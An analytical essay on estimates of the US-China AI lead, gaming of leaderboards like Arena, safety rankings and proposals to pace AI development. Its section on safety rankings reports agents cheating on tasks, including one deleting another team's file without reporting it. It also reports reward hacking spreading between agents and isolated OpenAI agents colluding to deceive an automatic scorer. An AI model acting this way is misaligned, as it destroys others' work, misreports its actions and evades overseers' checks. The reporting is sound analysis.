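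The delivery company DoorDash was using an earlier Kimi model for simpler work before K3 existed, and the coding company Cursor had built one of its products using Kimi. The head of the software company Kong told Axios that use of open-weight models had surged over the previous quarter because the flagship American ones were "too expensive." K3 cost $15 per million output tokens (the units of text a model produces), compared with $50 for Fable 5. A buyer choosing between them needs to know whether the cheaper model can do the job, but not how many months separate the two.

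### The race story

Even if no single decision can be traced to an estimate, a steady supply of estimates could do harm by making readers see AI as a race. A lag stated in months implies that both countries have the same goal, and it encourages readers to ask when the one behind will overtake the other. This may misdescribe what China is doing. thezvi believes the Chinese government is deliberately following, letting American companies go first and then spreading cheap, efficient models around the world. On that view, taking the lead would require a large and expensive change of strategy, so a shrinking lag doesn't mean China is about to overtake.

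The claim that China has caught up is also useful to people with other aims. thezvi writes that those who make it often want to argue against regulating AI at all, and compares the result to the "missile gap" of the Cold War. The claim also draws attention away from problems that don't depend on who is ahead. Chatham House complained that Washington and Beijing had spent the week of K3 arguing about whose models the world should use, when the most important news was the rogue OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face.

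But politicians and experts don't need a figure to talk about a race. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a congressional hearing that "we are in a race, and the stakes could not be higher," according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. He based his case on computing power. Another witness, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, did use a figure, recalling that people used to consider China about seven months behind. That more reassuring estimate made the present look worse by comparison.

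Someone who gives an estimate can also warn against racing. Sullivan gave his estimate of six months and said at the same event that the most important race might be "avoiding a race to the bottom" on safety.

The reply to the critics is that new models cause alarm whether or not anyone publishes careful estimates, and that careful estimates are the best way to correct it. The first claim fits what happened in July. Shares fell on the day K3 was released, and the boldest headline relied on Arena's rankings, which would have appeared even if Epoch AI, CAISI and UK AISI had never published anything. Preliminary results on Epoch AI's index gave less cause for alarm, because they put K3 exactly on the existing Chinese trend, as a strong model that arrived about when expected.

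The K3 assessment came out seven days after the model, and that speed seems to matter. In Just Security, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in 2025, but that the Commerce Department then held the results for months because its leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. The panic over R1 had passed by the time the public could have read them.

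It is less clear that corrections reach the people who were alarmed. A summary published after July, Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, still put the gap at a couple of weeks in its headline. Fedasiuk himself sounded less certain within days, telling Chow in an article about Washington's next steps, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

Careful figures also contributed to the alarm. Axios compared K3's place in Arena's rankings with CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek's best model was eight months behind, and suggested that the American "cushion" might have collapsed. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because Arena's ranking came from votes on web pages and CAISI's estimate came from tests in five subjects. On Epoch AI's index, which uses the same method for both dates, the best Chinese model of May was 6.0 months behind when it came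 out and K3 was 5.3 months behind in July, a gain of about three weeks for China.

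## Public rankings of AI companies

Unlike ministers, AI companies can test their rivals' products themselves, so they learn little from a public ranking. But they can still have good reason to react to one, because many of the customers they compete for do little testing of their own and may choose a model near the top of the list.

Company rankings also change much more often than estimates for countries. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records new models added on consecutive days in October 2026. It also describes a revised method for scoring how reliably AI agents use a computer's command line, which moved many models up or down although the models had not changed.

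In March 2026, the leading companies were almost level in Arena's votes. Stanford HAI lists the best models from Anthropic at 1,503 points, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481. With a 22-point lead, Anthropic's model should win about 53 of every 100 comparisons with OpenAI's. In early 2023, OpenAI led Google by 205 points, enough to win about 76 of every 100 comparisons. Because the top four were so close in 2026, someone who read only that OpenAI was fourth might wrongly think it had fallen well behind.

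Artificial Analysis, which uses benchmarks instead of votes, ranked the companies differently in July, with Anthropic just ahead of OpenAI and Moonshot third. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

### OpenAI's code red

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent employees a memo declaring a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including advertising and autonomous agents. Fortune (2025) quotes Altman as writing, "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT." PPC Land adds that the delayed agents were for health and shopping, and that OpenAI also postponed a personal assistant called Pulse.

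SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025) reports that Altman wanted ChatGPT to become faster, more reliable and more personal. OpenAI also planned to release a new reasoning model the following week. *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025) reports that Altman said the model was ahead of Gemini 3 in internal evaluations. A week after the memo, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told a Fortune conference that the company was pushing to improve its models faster in its chosen areas of focus.

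Benchmarks were only part of the pressure on OpenAI. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI CEO declares “code red” as Gemini gains 200 million users*, reported that Gemini 3 had beaten ChatGPT on some benchmarks and won prominent praise on social media, and that Gemini had gained 200 million users in three months. The priorities in Altman's memo suggest that he was worried mainly about users. They included speed and personalisation, which do little for most benchmark scores, but people may leave a chatbot that is slow or unreliable.

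The new reasoning model suggests that OpenAI also cared about test results. But OpenAI had done its own comparison of the model with Gemini 3, so it would have known how the two compared even without a published ranking. Google had declared its own "code red" over ChatGPT three years earlier, before Arena existed.

Revenue was a less direct concern. According to Fortune, Altman postponed several projects meant to bring in money and help OpenAI break even by 2030. OpenAI would hardly have started by delaying its advertising if it had been worried only about that year's income. But it wasn't profitable and needed many users to attract investors, so losing users to Google could have hurt its finances later.

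The delayed projects that the press named were all commercial products, not safety work. So OpenAI tried to catch up at least partly by giving up future revenue, an option that the 2013 race model leaves out. The list of delayed products doesn't show whether OpenAI also shortened the safety testing of its new reasoning model, which would be expected if the warning about racing is right.

### How companies game rankings

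If customers pay attention to a ranking, a company can gain from a higher score even when its model is no better. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of two million Arena comparisons. They found that a few large companies had been testing many versions of their models under anonymous labels and publishing only the score of the version they chose to release. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4. (Several members of the team worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.)

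Testing many versions raises the best score even if the versions are all equally good, because chance errors push some scores up. If those errors follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ, the highest score among 10 identical versions will be about 1.5σ too high on average, and among 50 about 2.2σ.

Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper puts it at about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily and that the real gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Under the formula, the first figure requires a σ of about 65 points, the second about 27, and Arena's only about 5.

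A spread of 27 or 65 points is plausible only if voters really do like some versions more than others. Arena's main defence is that the effect of luck fades as new visitors vote. That is true, but new votes don't remove real differences between versions. Arena thinks it is good for companies to find their best version this way, but that depends on whether the version Arena's visitors like most is also the best at other things.

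Singh and colleagues also tried it on Arena, entering two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each score was uncertain by about 20 points, so chance is enough to explain the difference, as Arena pointed out. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and chance may explain part of that difference too. But if just 22 of those 38 points were real, choosing the better version added as many points as the gap between first and fourth place in March 2026.

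A company can also train its model specifically to score well on a ranking. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions that imitates Arena. The version trained on a mixture with 70% Arena data won 49.9% of its comparisons, while the version trained without any won 23.5%. The extra data did little to improve performance on other tasks. Arena objected that an AI model grades ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show how human voters would judge the models. Singh and colleagues note that scores on ArenaHard and Arena are 98.6% correlated, but a correlation among ordinary models might not hold for one trained specifically on this kind of question, so the effect on Arena scores remains uncertain.

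Large companies have had the most data for this kind of tuning. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third.

Companies can also choose which scores the public sees. Meta's entry on Arena for Llama 4 Maverick was a version customised to please human voters. Arena said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025), then added the downloadable version to its rankings. When Singh and colleagues' paper came out a few weeks later, Willison complained that Arena's first replies avoided the paper's most interesting point, that companies could test dozens of versions and quietly withdraw all but the best.

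Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still lets companies test several versions privately without publishing the scores of the rejected ones. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to end this practice and to set a public limit on the number of versions tested, such as three at a time, but the policy's only limit is what Arena's system can handle.

Arena has made other rules stricter. If a company has tested a model anonymously, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. In 2025, Arena had proposed doing this only when a company tested more than ten versions at once. A company that offers a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model, and Arena removes the score if the released model differs. Arena also now lists every model it has retired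 from voting, as Singh and colleagues had recommended.

These rules should remove most of the lucky scores and make a repeat of the Llama 4 episode harder, but they don't stop a company from picking the version that voters like best. Arena also has a financial interest, because the laboratories it ranks pay it for private evaluations. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* warns that even the appearance of favouritism could damage trust in the public ranking.

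The votes themselves can be manipulated. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) tested strategic voting, model entry and prompt selection on Arena data, and found that all three could move models substantially with little effort. The data set was smaller than Arena's full ranking, where an attacker would probably need more votes. But the leaders are so close that very few votes can matter. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites an analysis in which removing 0.003% of the votes changed which model came first.

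### Rankings of safety

If companies will work this hard for a better capability score, a public ranking of safety might lead them to compete on safety too. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, launched such a ranking, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks, including one that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was using, and didn't report it.

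These are some of the results across the 25 scenarios:

| Company | Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
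| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences here are much larger than those on Arena. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order near the top could easily change, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large for errors of that size to explain. Google's models are spread over most of the table, so a single safety rank for Google is nearly meaningless, and a customer needs the result for the particular model.

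The order also depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. In July, UK AISI had found the opposite order for OpenAI and Anthropic when it looked for cheating in cybersecurity tests. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives cheating rates of 11.4% to 14.1% for three OpenAI models and 7.8% and 9.1% for two Anthropic models. AISI tested older models on different tasks, so both results can be right. It called its figures lower bounds because the AI monitor it used to detect cheating can miss cases.

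The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies instead of models in its AI Safety Index. A panel of experts gives each company letter grades in areas such as risk assessment and plans for controlling very powerful systems. No company scored above a C+ in the 2025 editions. The index can cover precautions that tests of a finished model would not detect, such as whether employees can safely report a problem. But a company can improve its grade by publishing a better policy, and publishing a policy is easier than following it.

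### Safer models or better scores

Gray Swan's tracker is only a few days old, so it is too early to know whether any company will change its models because of it. If a company's grade on the Future of Life Institute's index improved from one year to the next, that wouldn't show that the index had prompted the improvement, because companies also write safety policies to satisfy governments and customers.

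Gray Swan has made some kinds of gaming harder than they are on Arena. It keeps its test questions private, so developers can't easily train on them, and it says it publishes every result, so a company can't suppress a bad score for a released model. But a company can still advertise the benchmarks it did well on and ignore the others.

A developer may also be able to choose among versions before release, because Gray Swan sells private evaluations to developers. (Gray Swan pays for the public evaluations itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest.) This could be good, since customers should want a company to release the version that cheats least, but not if that version has only learned to avoid the kinds of cheating that Gray Swan looks for. An agent could also get a perfect score by giving up on every task, so the cheating rate is more informative alongside the share of tasks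 that the agent completes honestly.

Even if a low cheating score is accurate, it may not hold when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads, in experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, and 34% still cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject one. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

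The attack on Hugging Face in July involved a group of this kind. Faisal reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive an automatic scorer. OpenAI's newer models have the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's table, but a company that wants to run hundreds of them together would need a test of the whole group.

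Safety rankings have one advantage over capability rankings. In the race models, precautions only slow a company down. But if customers prefer agents that don't delete other people's files, precautions also help a company sell its product, and a public ranking lets customers see which company has taken them. That gives companies a reason to compete for a good score, and an outside check could show whether better scores reflect better behavior. If next year's models cheat less on Gray Swan's current scenarios but just as often on new ones that UK AISI writes without telling the developers, the companies will mostly have improved their scores.

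## Estimates of a lead as a basis for slowing down

A company gives up very little by taking precautions its customers like. It gives up more by slowing down, because rivals gain ground, so how much it can slow down depends on how far ahead it is. This is an argument for publishing estimates, contrary to the usual warning. A leader that doesn't know the size of its lead may fear the worst and hurry, but if it knows it is eight months ahead, it can use some of that time for safety.

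Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "every month of lead will matter for safety." In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he used this as a reason to stay well ahead of China. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has since argued for using the lead to slow down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access employees have, that democratic countries and their companies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that they then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thought that gaining "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

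According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argues that without China, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. An estimate of the lead would then determine how much they slow down. If the estimate is too low, the leader rushes unnecessarily, and if it is too high, the leader slows down by more than its actual lead.

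### Six weeks out of how many months

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

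How substantial it is depends on the lead, and on how much progress a six-week delay really costs:

| Lead | Share used up if the delay costs six weeks | Share used up if it costs three days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 92% | 6.6% |
| 4 months | 35% | 2.5% |
| 6 months | 23% | 1.6% |
| 8 months | 17% | 1.2% |
| 12 months | 12% | 0.8% |

Published estimates of the American lead in 2026 covered most of this range. Anthropic was giving up nearly all of the lead if the shortest estimate was right, and about a sixth of it if CAISI's estimate of eight months was right.

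If a leader stops completely, the time it has before the follower catches up is the forward-looking lag, but these percentages are based on the published lag. If the follower improves at half the leader's pace, a published lag of eight months gives the leader sixteen months, and six weeks is only 9% of that.

Taking time to improve security can also increase a company's expected lead, because a thief who copies the model eliminates the lead at once. Suppose a company is eight months ahead and has a 30% chance of having its model stolen. Its expected lead is 5.6 months. If it gives up six weeks to cut the chance of theft to 10%, its expected lead rises to about six months.

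### Why six weeks may come to two or three days

The last column of the table comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland reports that the median effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities in the group's model is two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

The reason is that Anthropic delayed one training run and did not stop research. Its staff can go on testing ideas with the models they already have, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. The company loses only the extra help that the new model would have given during the six weeks when it would otherwise have existed. If research goes 6% slower without it, the loss is 6% of 42 days, or two and a half days. (The 6% is invented, but it shows how a long delay can have a short effect.)

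A rule that applies to every new model has a larger effect because the delays add up. Amodei suggests that the law should make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up for as long as AI is speeding up AI research, would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait would delay it by only four months, because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

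If Lifland is right, Anthropic could have delayed safely with almost any lead, so the delay isn't much evidence that knowing about a large lead makes a company cautious. Anthropic also didn't need a published estimate, because it can test rivals' released models itself. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the delay set the company back, since it might have just finished one round of pretraining and have other uses for its computers. Another guessed that American companies had become less worried about Chinese developers catching up because they had made it harder for those developers to train on their models' output. If so, knowing about its lead may have helped Anthropic slow down, but this is only a guess.

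### How much safety a lead can buy

Extra time helps only if people can use it to make AI safer. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but describes the objection that slowing AI progress could also slow alignment research, because researchers need powerful models to study and may need them as assistants. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense for a similar reason, since researchers could have learned little about deception or loss of control from the weak models of the time. He thinks they can learn an almost endless amount from today's models.

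Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms and a rising safety threshold can be used to work out how long a lead has to be. In its cautious outcome, the leader advances some distance above the threshold, where disaster is possible, and then stops until the threshold or its rival catches up, while the rival keeps going at full speed.

If safety advances half as fast as a firm working at full speed, a leader that is two months of work above the threshold has to wait four months for safety to catch up, so it needs a lead of at least four months. An eight-month lead would cover four months of work above the threshold. If safety advances at only a tenth of full speed, an eight-month lead covers just under three and a half weeks of such work.

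Amodei and Lifland disagree about something like this speed. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants an international agreement, and would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. But even his "year or two" is longer than most estimates of the lead, so the United States would need China's cooperation or a way to lengthen its lead.

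Amodei's answer on China, as summarised in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that America has other ways to restrain its rival and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi, who estimated Kimi K3's lag in July. Whether the advantage is large enough depends on which abilities one counts. Bauschard asks what it means to lead in AI when one country might have the best model and another the most factories using AI. If the fear is that AI will take over AI research, the leader should base any slowdown on how far ahead its AI is at that research, which a general index may not show.

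### China's view of the lead

Amodei's September essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment for making them. Export controls lengthen the lead, so by his argument they also give the leader more time to work on safety. China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI," according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

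In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026), Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang found that people in Chinese technology and policy circles, much like their American counterparts, were sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it. Their doubts may be easier to overcome than the ministry's statement suggests. But in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib argues that China won't sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. An estimate that America is eight months ahead could therefore make Americans more willing to slow down but the Chinese less willing to freeze both countries' current positions.

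A very large lead could also frighten the country behind. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the advantage became permanent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also list preventive war among the risks of racing. Critics of publication usually have a milder reaction in mind, in which the country behind pushes to catch up. It would take far more than a published lag of a few months to make a government consider war.

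Before American and Chinese officials' planned dialogue on AI in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both sides to discuss losing control of AI and moderating the speed of its development, though it did not expect a treaty. Amodei later praised the White House for steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Such a hotline wouldn't show either side how fast the other is developing AI. The two governments don't seem to have agreed on any limit to the pace of development, since Salib was still discussing how to get such a deal in October, and Lifland in December.

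### The models that outsiders can't test

A more basic problem with using public estimates to decide how long a company can slow down is that companies hold stronger models than they release. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed their companies could release these models safely.

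If both sides held back their models for the same length of time, the published lag would still be right. It goes wrong when the delays differ:

published lag = true lag + follower's release delay − leader's release delay

Suppose the follower's best internal model is always six months behind the leader's:

| True lag | Leader's release delay | Follower's release delay | Published lag |
|---|---|---|---|
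| 6 months | 1 month | 1 month | 6 months |
| 6 months | 5 months | 1 month | 2 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 4 months | 9 months |
| 6 months | 8 months | 1 month | Follower appears 1 month ahead |

The second row resembles July 2026, when Mythos Preview was not on general sale and some of the press reported that the American lead was gone. A government that believes such a figure may press the leader to hurry. In the third row, a leader that plans around the published figure overestimates the time it has by three months.

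Withholding a model can lengthen the true lead while shortening the one shown in public rankings. The essay *America First* asks how much of each foreign release depends on what American companies have already made public. Nobody has measured this, but suppose half of a follower's progress comes from that public work. If American companies kept their new models private and continued to improve them, the follower would slow to half speed once it had learned what it could from the old ones. The rankings would still show the gap closing, because they would compare the follower only with the models already released.

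Outsiders sometimes try to judge hidden models by the computing power that went into them. In the December paper on Anthropic's forecasts from pretraining loss, Kaplan gave two reasons to distrust this method. He wrote that better methods had contributed more to recent progress than computing power had, and that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models had typically been too high.

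Pretraining loss itself is a more direct measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree to limits on perplexity, which is the same measurement in another form. A perplexity of 10 means that a model is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it had ten equally likely options. Pachocki lists the difficulty of comparing companies among the proposal's problems. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports such limits as one measure among several but points out that companies could game them. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable.

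The outside evaluators in Amodei's plan could test the models directly. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and if other American companies did the same, evaluators could compare the companies' best internal models even if those models were never released. This would not improve estimates of China's position unless Chinese companies also let evaluators in.

### Seeing a rival's progress late

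Evaluators also matter because nobody wants to slow down while a rival secretly speeds up. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Fudenberg and Koh's model shows what a firm could gain by cheating. A firm's profits grow when its own AI improves and shrink when its rival's does. Suppose a year of full-speed progress adds 50 percentage points to a firm's profit growth, the same progress by its rival subtracts 30, and safety advances at half that speed. Profits then grow by 20% a year if both firms race and by 10% if both slow to the pace of safety. Slowing down together lowers each firm's profit growth by 10 points, which is worthwhile if racing brings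 disaster at a rate of more than about 10% a year.

A firm that races while its rival keeps to the slower pace does better still, with profits growing by 35% a year until the rival reacts. If the rival sees the cheating at once, it can speed up at once, and the cheat gains almost nothing. In a version of the model where progress stays hidden until deployment, the cheat builds up half a month of lead for every month of delay, so a six-month delay gives it a three-month head start. (In that version hidden models are also harmless until deployment. This is doubtful when companies use them for research and find them hard to control.)

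If the danger is low, quick observation doesn't help, because both firms prefer to race. If the danger is high enough, caution is the only outcome in the model. In between, either racing or caution can sustain itself, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Reliable news that a rival is keeping to a slower pace could make the most difference in this middle range.

News about rivals has to be accurate, though. Suppose two companies have agreed to go slowly, and each check on a rival has a 5% chance of wrongly showing that it has sped up. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 19% with four checks and 46% with monthly checks. If every alarm restarts the race, checking more often makes the agreement less likely to last. Estimates of who is ahead are noisy enough for this to matter, since the uncertainty in Kimi K3's score alone corresponded to nearly three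 months.

Fast observation can also weaken restraint by bringing a follower back into the race. In some patent-race models, a follower that is far behind gives up. If it learns that the leader has stopped for a year, it may decide to start again. The leader would have been safer pausing quietly, unless it needed the pause to persuade others to stop.

A firm must also be able to act on what it sees. In a second 2026 model, about how the speed of monitoring affects a race, Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is irreversible. An AI company that had stopped for good could do nothing about a rival that carried on. Real companies can restart, and Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a plan that relies on this. One company stops trying to make its models more capable, moves staff to safety and products, and resumes training if its rivals don't follow. Irving concedes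 that promises that depend on rivals' behaviour rely on ambiguous evidence, and that companies tend not to act on such evidence.

Rankings of released models can't provide better evidence in time. If a rival secretly speeds up in January and releases the resulting model in June, a company that stopped in January will have lost about half a year before it finds out.

### The case against secret development

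If late information is a danger, companies could tell people what they have built. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues against developing the most powerful AI in secret. He used to think that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can regardless, and that the Chinese government will find out anyway. He points out that the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

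Kokotajlo wants companies to publish their most relevant internal measurements, let employees describe how the company uses its models, and give thousands of outside researchers closely monitored access. Critics reply that this would help followers, who would learn which lines of research work, could show investors what was possible, and might train their own models on the output. Saying only that a company's best internal model is six months ahead of its public one would reveal much less, because it doesn't explain how the company built the model. A rival could still use it to ask its government or investors for more money.

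Supporters of openness answer that investors and people in the industry mostly know who is ahead already. Politicians and the public know less, and without a credible source they can dismiss warnings as hype. The main American companies do seem to know, because their employees talk to one another and change jobs. It is less certain that Chinese companies know, or small developers without spies or contacts in San Francisco.

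Kokotajlo's claim about rivals fits a Chinese company that is short of chips, since news of an American breakthrough won't get it more chips. It fits Anthropic less well, if Anthropic's delay was a real sacrifice. The claim also conflicts with the hope behind pacing. If rivals will go as fast as they can whatever they learn, openness does little harm, but it won't get them to slow down either. If they would slow down when they saw others doing so, then they do respond to news about each other, and news of a breakthrough could speed them up.
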